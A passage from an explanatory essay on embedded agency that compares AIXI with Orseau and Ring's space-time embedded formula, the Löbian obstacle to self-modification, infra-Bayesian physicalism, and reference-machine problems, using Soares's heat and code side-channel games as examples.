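Here $\pi_1$ is the program the designer puts into the world, and $\Pi^l$ is the set of programs of at most $l$ bits. At later times, $\pi_t$ is the content of the agent's part of the world, and $\Pi$ is the set of all possible contents. The function $\rho$ gives the probability of each content given all earlier contents. The utility function $u$ gives each history a value between 0 and 1, and $\gamma_t$ is the weight of time $t$. The formula adds up the expected value of the whole future that follows from $\pi_1$, and $\pi^*$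 is the program that maximizes this total.

The limit $l$ applies only to the first program, so the agent can later grow as far as the world allows. The formula also needs no limit on computing time, because $\rho$ already reflects how fast the world runs the agent.

Orseau and Ring give an example based on the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to the states of their neighbours. The designer fills in a square of cells, and anything may surround it. One pattern inside the square is the agent's "heart", and $u$ is 1 for as long as the heart survives. Moving patterns called gliders may enter the square and destroy the heart. The best starting square keeps the heart alive longest on average, and it may have to learn about its surroundings to avoid the gliders.

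The agent may also drift away from its original cells or merge with its surroundings. The formula still applies, because after the first step $\pi_t$ may cover any part of the world, or all of it. But the formula then no longer specifies which part is the agent. Orseau and Ring accept this, and list the boundary of the agent and the meaning of its death among the questions their framework raises.

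### Code and heat in the score

Let $\rho$ describe Rob's machine, Omega and its thermometer in the Heating Up game. The simple cooperator and the program that performs AIXItl's whole calculation before cooperating have the same policy, so Hutter's model does not distinguish between them.

The new formula gives them different values. Suppose the game lasts 100 rounds, each round counts equally, and $u$ is the number of points Rob wins in the round divided by 3. The simple cooperator wins 2 points in every round, so its value is 2/3. The other program heats Rob up, so Omega defects in every round and Rob gets 1 point per round, as he would if he exploited. The program's value is therefore 1/3.

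The formula starts from the program itself, and $\rho$ covers everything that follows from running it, so heat needs no separate term. If $\rho$ describes the two-cell game, the program that rewrites itself as the smallest idle machine scores higher than the one that only stops moving. In front of the prize box, a program that computes X slowly scores higher than one that overheats computing it. An agent can also gain by changing its hardware, for example by adding a fan, which Orseau and Ring count as an advantage of their definition.

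An accurate $\rho$ includes side channels, even those the designer never thought of. For example, if a circuit picks up radio signals from a nearby computer, a correct description of the physics includes those signals, whether or not anyone has called them an input.

In terms of Soares's three requirements, the designer locates the agent by writing it into the world. What the agent "could have done" is what would have happened if the designer had written something else, and $u$ scores the outcome. Orseau and Ring conclude that only whoever writes the first program makes a genuine choice, though they add that programmers are part of the universe too.

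### How much the designer has to know

The formula works only if someone supplies $\rho$. Hutter gives a rule for weighting every environment and updating the weights when percepts arrive. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that Orseau and Ring's framework has no such rule, because it assumes nothing about how an agent observes its world. Soares objects that $\rho$ must already describe our beliefs about the environment, so the framework "sheds little light" on how an agent inside the world should form such beliefs. Orseau and Ring themselves write that "we greatly lack insight into $\rho$".

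Solomonoff's weights, which Hutter used for AIXI and a designer could also use for $\rho$, contain no information about the computer that will run the program. AIXI can start without this information because its calculation takes place outside the world, but an agent inside the world can learn how its machine works only if its program already runs on that machine.

One forum contributor suggested a compromise. The designer starts with Solomonoff's weights, then multiplies a hypothesis's weight by a number $p$ between 0 and 1 for every step in which the machine departs from its specification. If $p$ is small, such as 1/1000, the agent can mostly rely on its machine but could still discover that someone is able to open the case and change the memory. With $p = 0$ it could never discover this, and with $p = 1$ the specification would make no difference.

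The formula is also limited because it doesn't describe how the best program reasons. An embedded agent affects the world even by calculating the consequences of its own calculations, so it may have to reason about its own reasoning. Orseau and Ring avoid this problem by valuing every program from the outside and choosing the best. That program may deal with self-reference or ignore it, whichever scores higher. In the Heating Up game, the best program on Rob's machine could be one that always cooperates and learns nothing.

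The best program doesn't have to learn unless $\rho$ includes uncertainty that matters. Suppose Omega's thermometer has an even chance of being broken, in which case it always reads cool and Omega always cooperates.

| Program | Points if the thermometer works | Points if it is broken | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates without calculating | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Calculates and exploits in every round | 100 | 300 | 200 |
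| Exploits in round 1, and afterwards only if Omega cooperated | 199 | 300 | 249.5 |

The third program calculates once to find out whether heat matters, then decides whether to go on calculating. AIXItl can't do this without an added command, because it calculates before every action. Orseau and Ring's definition selects such a program, but the designer has to find it and must already know about thermometers.

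Putting the code inside the environment also means that no agent is best in every environment. For any agent, there is an environment that detects its code and always gives it a reward of 0, while giving every other agent a reward of 1. Hutter's model excludes such environments because they respond to code. Orseau and Ring's class includes them, so which agent is best depends entirely on the probabilities $\rho$ assigns to them.

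Wyeth and Hutter grant in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* that treating an agent as bits on the environment's tape seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but they doubt that a theory with so few assumptions can explain much about intelligence. Hutter's formula describes a way of learning and planning that one can analyse in any computable environment, while Orseau and Ring's describes only which program one would want, and everything else depends on $\rho$.

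### An agent that chooses its own successor

Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, consider a self-improving agent that decides what its next version should be. This agent faces the same question as the programmers who wrote the first version.

They simplify the model to a single choice. The agent makes one observation $o$ and takes one action $a$, which includes both a physical command and the internal state that the agent will have afterwards. Keeping its code is therefore as much a choice as changing it. A function $EU(o,a)$ gives the expected utility of each action. If the action leaves the agent with policy $\pi'$, its expected utility is

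$$EU(o,a) = P'(*)\,EU'_* + \sum_{o'} P'(o')\,EU'(o', \pi'(o'))$$

Here $P'(o')$ is the probability that the next observation is $o'$, and $EU'$ gives the expected utility of the response that $\pi'$ chooses. The symbol $*$ stands for a breakdown of the boundary between agent and environment, after which the agent no longer receives observations and responds to them. Suppose there is a 1% chance that an anvil will fall on the machine, an outcome with a value of 0, and every other outcome has a value of 0.8. The total is then 0.792. Moving the machine out of danger is worthwhile if it lowers the value of the other outcomes by less than 0.008.

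To stay safe, the agent takes a default action unless one of its components suggests an alternative and supplies a formal proof that it is at least as good. The component might suggest creating a new version of the agent that works the same way. To prove that the new version will act well, the agent has to prove that whatever the new version proves is true. If both versions use the same proof system, that system has to prove its own reliability. According to Löb's theorem, which is related to Gödel's incompleteness theorems, no consistent system of this kind can do so in general. The agent then can't justify even a harmless change to its code. Fallenstein and Soares call this the Löbian obstacle.

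Letting the agent trust its successors isn't enough to solve the problem. Suppose the agent wants a button pressed and doesn't care when. It reasons that if it waits, its next version will either press the button or prove that the button will be pressed later, so waiting is fine. Every later version reasons the same way, so the button is never pressed.

One partial solution is a series of systems, each of which can prove that the one below it is reliable. An agent that starts with the seventh system above the bottom can justify only seven rewrites. A more promising version uses an infinite series and permits any number of rewrites, but it covers only statements of a certain form, such as that the AI doesn't destroy the world before a given time.

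This agent can treat its readable code as part of a decision. Two actions may send the same command to Rob's motors but leave different programs in his registers, and $EU$ can differ between them. The agent can also choose a successor that calculates less. But $EU$ depends only on $o$ and $a$, not on how the agent arrived at $a$, so the model still leaves out the heat produced by the present decision. Two agents that choose the same action get the same value, even if one found it immediately and the other overheated while searching for a proof.

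### Which programs is the universe running?

Kosoy and Appel describe agents that can find themselves in the universe without starting from a rule that marks certain wires as inputs. Each hypothesis describes the physical state of the universe, the outputs of programs, and how the two are related. A mathematical operation called the bridge transform then works out which computations the universe might be running. An agent can find itself by determining on which inputs the universe runs the agent's source code.

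For example, suppose an agent doesn't know whether a certain program outputs 7 or 8, and a display shows 7. Under one hypothesis, the display shows the program's output. If the program output 8, the display would show 8, so the universe must be running the program, or at least something that determines its output. Under another, the display shows 7 whatever the program outputs, so it gives no reason to think that the universe is running the program.

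This test requires the agent to be uncertain about the program's output. If the agent already knows that 2+2 is 4, no physical state it considers possible conflicts with this fact, and the universe trivially counts as computing it. Kosoy adds that with ordinary probabilities, the bridge transform would imply that almost every program is always running. She and Appel instead use Knightian uncertainty, in which an agent considers a set of probability assignments without saying how likely each one is. They call this "infra-Bayesian" reasoning. It also suits an agent that is smaller than its universe and can't describe all of it.

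The agent needs the same kind of uncertainty about its own future behaviour, so that it can consider what would follow from different outputs of the source code it has. A hypothesis can include Omega, its thermometer and every register on Rob's machine, so the agent can represent being inspected or measured. But it can control these effects only to the extent that they depend on its source code's output. If Omega rewards only one of two programs that have the same outputs, the other program can't become the rewarded one by choosing an output.

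The theory also requires an agent's preferences to satisfy the monotonicity principle, which is roughly that running more computations is never worse. For example, a selfish agent without memory that can have only two experiences, being in a red room and being in a green room, may prefer either room to the other. But having both experiences must be at least as good as having one, and having neither must be the worst outcome. More generally, the destruction of the universe is always the worst outcome, and adding another world can't make things worse, however unpleasant life there is.

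People can imagine fates worse than death, and the version of AIXI with only negative rewards walks off a cliff to escape its penalties. An agent that obeys the monotonicity principle can never prefer death. Kosoy calls this the strongest objection to the theory. A year after publishing it, she wrote that every solution she knew required accepting a strange philosophical claim, but that the theory was still her best guess about how an agent should reason from inside the universe.

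### A model from 2025

In *The World Is Bigger!*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) return to agents inside grids like the Game of Life, to study agents that always have more to learn because they are smaller than their world. Their agent is an automaton made of three groups of cells, which hold its inputs, outputs and internal state. These cells follow the same local rule as every other cell in the world.

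Lewandowski and colleagues prove that such an agent fits the usual picture of an agent exchanging actions and observations with a partly hidden environment when, over a fixed number of steps, nothing outside its internal state affects that state except through the input cells. This restricts only what flows into the agent. In the Game of Life, neighbouring cells affect each other, so the cells next to the internal state respond to it directly. The model therefore allows a side channel, although only the output cells count as actions. The paper does not mention heat or the reading of code.

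It also scores agents without counting such effects directly. Let $b$ be the record of an agent's inputs and outputs, and let $K$ be the length of the shortest program that prints a given record. The agent's "interactivity" is

$$K(b_{\text{future}}) - K(b_{\text{future}} \mid b_{\text{past}})$$

where the second term is the length of the shortest program that prints the future record when it is given the past one. An agent that repeats one action in an unchanging world scores close to zero, because its future is simple anyway. One with purely random inputs and outputs also scores close to zero, because its past doesn't help to predict its future. The highest scores go to agents whose behaviour is complex but predictable from what came before.

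A leak changes this score only if it eventually affects the agent's inputs or outputs. If Rob's heat made Omega defect, Rob might notice, and his record would be different. But his interactivity would depend on how complex and predictable the record was, not on how many points he won. In their experiments, Lewandowski and colleagues remove the outside world. The agent observes only its own past actions, so nothing can read its code or measure its temperature.

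## Does the omission disqualify AIXI as an ideal of agency?

Orseau and Ring's definition of the best agent takes code and heat into account, but somebody has to supply a complete description of the world first. AIXI can start without one, but its interface is narrow. Whether that tradeoff is acceptable depends on what people want from an ideal of agency.

Researchers use AIXI in at least four ways: as a definition of perfect behaviour, a yardstick for scoring other agents, a target for engineers to approximate, and a simplified model in which to prove theorems. A fault can make an ideal unsuitable for one purpose but not for another. The London Underground map, for example, distorts distances, which makes it a poor guide for walkers but not for train passengers.

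### A definition of perfect behaviour

In 2012 Hutter described AIXI as "more a theory or formal definition rather than an algorithm". On this definition, behaviour is perfect if it earns the highest expected reward under the universal weights, regardless of how much calculation it requires.

Hutter illustrated this in 2003 with RSA, a cipher whose public key contains the product of two large prime numbers. Anyone who knows the primes can decrypt a message quickly, but finding them from their product takes an enormous amount of calculation. The task is easy for AIXI because the decryption rule has a short description and AIXI needs little information to learn it. Hutter considered this separation of learning from calculation one of the key insights behind his theory, though he granted that computing time matters in the real world.

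Soares's prize box penalizes this kind of calculation. An agent that reverses the hash too fast destroys the prizes, so it has to calculate in the right way as well as reach the right answer, and AIXI's definition covers only the answer.

If a designer has already fixed the program and the hardware, and nobody predicts the agent's actions before it takes them, then whatever the machine leaks is a fact about its environment. In that case AIXI's rule is still a sensible standard for choosing actions, though not for choosing which machine to build.

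### What Hutter claimed for AIXItl

Soares concluded from his games that, among embodied agents, AIXItl is not superior to every other agent limited to time $t$ and length $l$. This contradicts Hutter's unqualified claim from 2000. Hutter had narrowed the claim by 2003, but in the chapter outline of that year's paper he still called AIXItl "superior to any other time t and length l bounded algorithm".

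The theorem in that paper is much more modest, because it compares only the programs' own estimates of their future reward. Let $w_k(h)$ be the estimate of program $p$ in turn $k$ after history $h$, and let $w'_k(h)$ be that of program $p'$. Hutter calls $p$ effectively at least as intelligent as $p'$ if

$$w_k(h) \geq w'_k(h) \quad \text{for every turn } k \text{ and every history } h$$

Hutter proved that AIXItl ranks at least as high in his intelligence ordering as any program within the same limits on length and computation time per cycle, provided that there is a short enough proof that the program never overestimates its reward.

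Hutter's theorem and Soares's conclusion are both true. The theorem implies very little about what the programs earn. Suppose the simple cooperator from the Heating Up game estimates its future reward at 0 every turn. This is never an overestimate, because the payoffs are never negative. AIXItl's estimates are also at least 0, so it ranks at least as high as the cooperator, even though AIXItl earns 100 points in 100 rounds and the cooperator earns 200.

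Soares does refute Hutter's broader claim that AIXItl can do every job as well as the best program within the limits, apart from needing about $2^l$ times as long per turn and a huge setup time. On a physical machine, AIXItl cannot do some jobs as well, however much time it gets.

The extra time matters by itself once all the programs have to run on the same machine. If the machine performs $2^{60}$ steps per turn and $l = 40$, AIXItl can give each of its candidates about a million steps. A rival chess program could use all $2^{60}$. The theorem doesn't cover such a program, so nothing guarantees that AIXItl would play as well. Soares could therefore have reached his conclusion without a thermometer or code reader, but his games also show a failure that remains even if AIXItl gets a machine $2^{40}$ times as fast as its rivals'.

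### What one can infer from a Legg-Hutter score

Suppose programs $p$ and $p'$, with policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$, each run in a world with side channels. Let $G(p)$ be the reward that $p$ earns there. Folding its leaks into the world gives the environment $\mu_p$, so $G(p)$ equals $V_{\mu_p}(\pi)$, the value of its policy in that environment. The difference between the two programs then splits into two parts:

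$$G(p) - G(p') = \big[V_{\mu_p}(\pi) - V_{\mu_p}(\pi')\big] + \big[V_{\mu_p}(\pi') - V_{\mu_{p'}}(\pi')\big]$$

The left bracket compares two policies in one environment. The difference between two agents' Legg-Hutter scores is a weighted sum of such comparisons. The right bracket compares one policy's performance in two environments that differ only because different programs leak different things. No term in the score corresponds to this second comparison.

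Let $p$ be AIXItl and $p'$ the simple cooperator, playing 100 rounds of the Heating Up game. AIXItl is hot, so Omega defects in every round of $\mu_p$ and either policy earns 100. The left bracket is therefore 0, and the right bracket, 100 − 200 = −100, accounts for the whole difference. A high score is evidence that an agent chooses its actions well across many environments. It is a useful guide to how the agent would perform in a world with side channels only if the right bracket is small there, as it would be for two chess programs on a locked server.

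Soares also considers measuring a physical agent against an AIXI that stands outside the world and runs on a hypercomputer, an imaginary machine more powerful than any computer. In the Heating Up game, this AIXI could operate Rob by remote control and work out each exploit without warming him. Once it had learned the game, it would earn 3 points per round, or nearly 300 in total. By this standard, the simple cooperator's 200 points would fall about a third short of ideal, but the shortfall is due to Rob's hardware, since no program running on Rob can earn more.

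The outside AIXI also doesn't always set an upper limit on performance. If it can send only Botworld's ordinary commands, it earns at most 1 point per round in the Precommitment game, where a small program that rewrites itself earns 100.

### A target for engineers

Hutter argued in 2003 that AIXI reduces the problem of building an intelligent machine to questions of computation. By 2012 he could point to a working approximation, MC-AIXI-CTW, which learned tic-tac-toe, Pac-Man and a simple form of poker by trial and error without being told the rules. Opponents in these games respond only to moves, so the approximation lost nothing by ignoring its own code and the heat its hardware gave off.

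Soares agreed that a good approximation of AIXI would be very competent, but denied that the field's only task is to build better approximations. A theorem by Leike and Hutter supports him. They assume that rewards count for less the later they arrive, so the early turns account for nearly all of an agent's score. A table that lists AIXI's action after every possible series of percepts in those turns therefore scores almost as high as AIXI. With two possible percepts and twenty turns, the table has about a million entries.

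Nobody has a general method for filling in such a table, but a robot with a completed table would hardly need to compute anything, so it would stay cool. A program that recalculated the same actions on every turn might overheat. Both are excellent approximations of AIXI by the Legg-Hutter measure, so an engineer who aims only for a high score has no reason to prefer the robot with the table.

Hutter never thought the formula was all a robot needs. His examples in 2003 were mainly predictors, gamblers and other agents without bodies. He pointed out that a robot may work perfectly until its battery is nearly empty and then stop before it has had time to learn about recharging. He concluded that a robot must start with some built-in abilities, much as animals have reflexes or a protected childhood.

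In 2012 he also guessed that a robot controlled by AIXI would probably improve itself, because this would increase its reward. Soares holds that AIXI cannot modify itself. Both can be right, since the robot might order a faster processor or build a better robot if its available actions allow it. But under its formula, AIXI still plans as if it will choose every later action itself.

### The ideal-gas defence

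In one forum discussion, a defender of AIXI compared it to the ideal gas law, which engineers use every day although no real gas obeys it. When another participant objected that the laws of physics mention no inputs or outputs, the defender answered that they mention no agents either. He said that both concepts belong to a higher level of description, and that an ant laying a scent trail sends information whatever its particles are doing. The other participant agreed that inputs and outputs are an abstraction, and said that this is why they fail in some circumstances.

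The comparison with the ideal gas law is worth pressing because, besides being useful, the law has errors that engineers can estimate and correct. It treats molecules as points that don't attract each other. For carbon dioxide at room temperature, it is wrong by about 0.5% at atmospheric pressure and about 0.05% at a tenth of that pressure, so engineers know when to trust it. In 1873 Johannes van der Waals corrected the law by adding two numbers for each gas, one for the attraction between its molecules and one for their size. His equation approaches the ideal law as the gas becomes less dense.

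AIXI is an idealisation of the same kind as the gas law when the world rarely reacts to the agent's leaks, a condition that corresponds to low pressure in a gas. Suppose an agent's total reward lies between 0 and 1, and the probability that anything in the world ever reacts to its leaks is at most $\delta$. A model that ignores the leaks then gives an expected reward that is off by at most $\delta$. For a chess program on a locked server, the error is probably far smaller than 0.01.

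### Does more computing power reduce the error?

AIXItl can make its own conditions less ideal by calculating more, whereas an engineer's more careful calculations don't raise the pressure of a gas.

Hutter expects AIXItl's behaviour to approach AIXI's, in some sense, as the limits on its programs and proofs increase. Each bit added to $l$ doubles the number of candidates. If running each candidate erases one bit, AIXItl gives off at least $2^l \times 2.9 \times 10^{-21}$ joules of heat per turn at room temperature. Suppose it gives off only this minimum and Omega notices anything above 100 joules. With $l = 74$, AIXItl gives off about 55 joules and Omega cooperates, but with $l = 75$ it gives off about 110 and Omega defects. The larger AIXItl is the better approximation by the standards of Hutter's model, but its payoff for cooperating has dropped from 2 to 1.

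More computing power doesn't reduce the loss in the Precommitment game, because Omega reads Rob's registers and finds the wrong layout however large AIXItl is. But more computing power may reduce the danger from falling anvils, because a better learner should need less tampering with its processor to learn what damage does.

The gas comparison thus works for some side channels and fails for others. Heat is the worst case, although a designer can deal with it by moving the computer elsewhere or adding a command that lets AIXItl sleep. Such repairs resemble van der Waals's two corrections, but his work for a wide range of gases, whereas each repair to AIXI deals with a particular side channel that somebody has already noticed.

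### The choice of reference machine

The claim that AIXI is optimal had problems even without side channels. Leike and Hutter showed that a bad choice of the universal machine that sets AIXI's weights can seriously harm its performance.

Leike and Hutter begin with any computable policy, however foolish, and add an environment that acts as a dogmatic threat. If the agent ever departs from the policy, this environment gives a reward of 0 forever after. They give the threat a weight of $1/2$ and AIXI's usual mixture of environments a weight of $\varepsilon/2$, for a small $\varepsilon$. As long as the agent follows the policy, both produce the same percepts, so no observation changes the ratio of their weights.

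With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, AIXI still assigns about 99% probability to receiving only zero rewards if it disobeys the policy. On a scale from 0 to 1, the expected value of disobeying is then less than 0.01, so AIXI obeys whenever it expects more than that from the policy. Suppose it earns a reward of 1 for each binary digit it predicts correctly, and the policy gets every third digit right. AIXI follows the policy and averages 1/3, although it could average 1/2 by tossing a coin.

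Requiring that a machine can run an ordinary machine's programs with only a short translation does not rule out the dogmatic machine, which needs just seven extra bits for $\varepsilon = 0.01$. The translation in the other direction is longer because it has to describe the policy. But limiting the length of both translations still requires choosing which machine counts as ordinary, and nobody has found a natural choice.

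The same trick works on the measure used to score agents. Leike and Hutter describe an environment in which the first action ordinary AIXI takes leads to a reward of 0 forever, and any other first action leads to a reward of 1 forever. If this environment has 99% of the weight, AIXI scores at most 0.01. With other weights, a policy of doing nothing can score arbitrarily close to the maximum.

Leike and Hutter also looked for a standard of optimality that isn't trivial and doesn't depend on the choice of universal Turing machine. The only candidate they found requires an agent's average shortfall from the best possible value to shrink to zero. AIXI doesn't meet it. An agent called BayesExp does, but only by exploring so much that it takes actions it believes will probably lose a lot of reward or be dangerous. They doubted that this was a good standard, since an agent can also meet it by entering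 a trap where no action makes any difference.

This left AIXI with one claim to optimality, which is that no other agent has a higher expected reward for a given set of weights. Side channels undermine that claim too. However sensible the weights are, the simple cooperator still earns twice as much as AIXItl in front of Omega's thermometer. The problem with weights is in one way more serious, because it can ruin AIXI even in a world without side channels. But the worst cases require a strange choice of machine, and the designer makes that choice but can't choose to build an agent without hardware.

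Leike and Hutter still thought that AIXI might serve as a gold standard for AI, provided that people treat it as a relative theory. A similar condition would cover side channels, since AIXI is optimal relative to a set of weights and to a world that responds only to its actions.

### A model to build on

Demski and Garrabrant call AIXI "a bit of a foil" in their account of embedded agents, but also an inspiration. They feel they really understand how Alexei, their example of an agent separate from its environment, works, and they want to understand Emmy, their embedded agent, equally well.

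"Embedded Agency" gives an example that shows how much AIXI's separation from its environment simplifies matters. An agent that knows its own program can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill. The program searches for proofs about the outcome of each choice. It takes the $5 if it can prove that this choice is better, and otherwise takes the $10. If the search is long enough, it takes the $5.

The reason is that in logic, "if A then B" is true whenever A is false. So if the agent takes the $5, the statement "if the agent takes the $10, it gets nothing" is true. Löb's theorem implies that the agent can prove this statement before it chooses. It then takes the $5 because of the proof, which makes the statement true. AIXI avoids this problem because its environments are functions that return an outcome for either choice.

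Researchers disagree about how to get from Alexei to Emmy. Soares said he was not dismissing AIXI, which he considered a powerful model of a very general kind of intelligence. MIRI wanted to study agents that acquire computing power, redesign themselves and keep their goals throughout, and his main complaint was that AIXI has no tools for this, not that computers can't run it. He therefore preferred to start from models made for the purpose, though he also invited others to look for variants of AIXI that could win his games.

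Wyeth thinks that the philosophical problems with AIXI are overstated and that theories of embedded agency should build on it. He expects fairly small changes to AIXI to work in practice, given enough computing power and some early guidance. He accepts that no fully satisfying theory of embedded agents exists, but doubts that the requirements for one are clear enough to have a single answer. He suspects that some critics abandon a whole approach at the first philosophical difficulty because they prefer inventing new approaches. Wyeth reports that Hutter is even less worried, because people who believed in souls mostly managed well enough. Hutter's reply concerns whether an agent would damage itself, and doesn't address the games involving code and heat.

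The results so far support Wyeth's view on where to start. Self-AIXI and the agents with reflective oracles all keep AIXI's method of weighing hypotheses, and researchers have proved theorems about what these agents will learn. Orseau and Ring's more general framework has produced fewer such results. But none of AIXI's descendants controls its own code or the heat its computation produces, which is the kind of control Soares asked for.

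Newer work still borrows from AIXI. Universal AI with Q-induction, an agent proposed in 2026, doesn't model its environment. It learns to predict the future reward that follows each action and uses those predictions to choose what to do. But it keeps Hutter's loop of actions and percepts, and therefore the same narrow interface.
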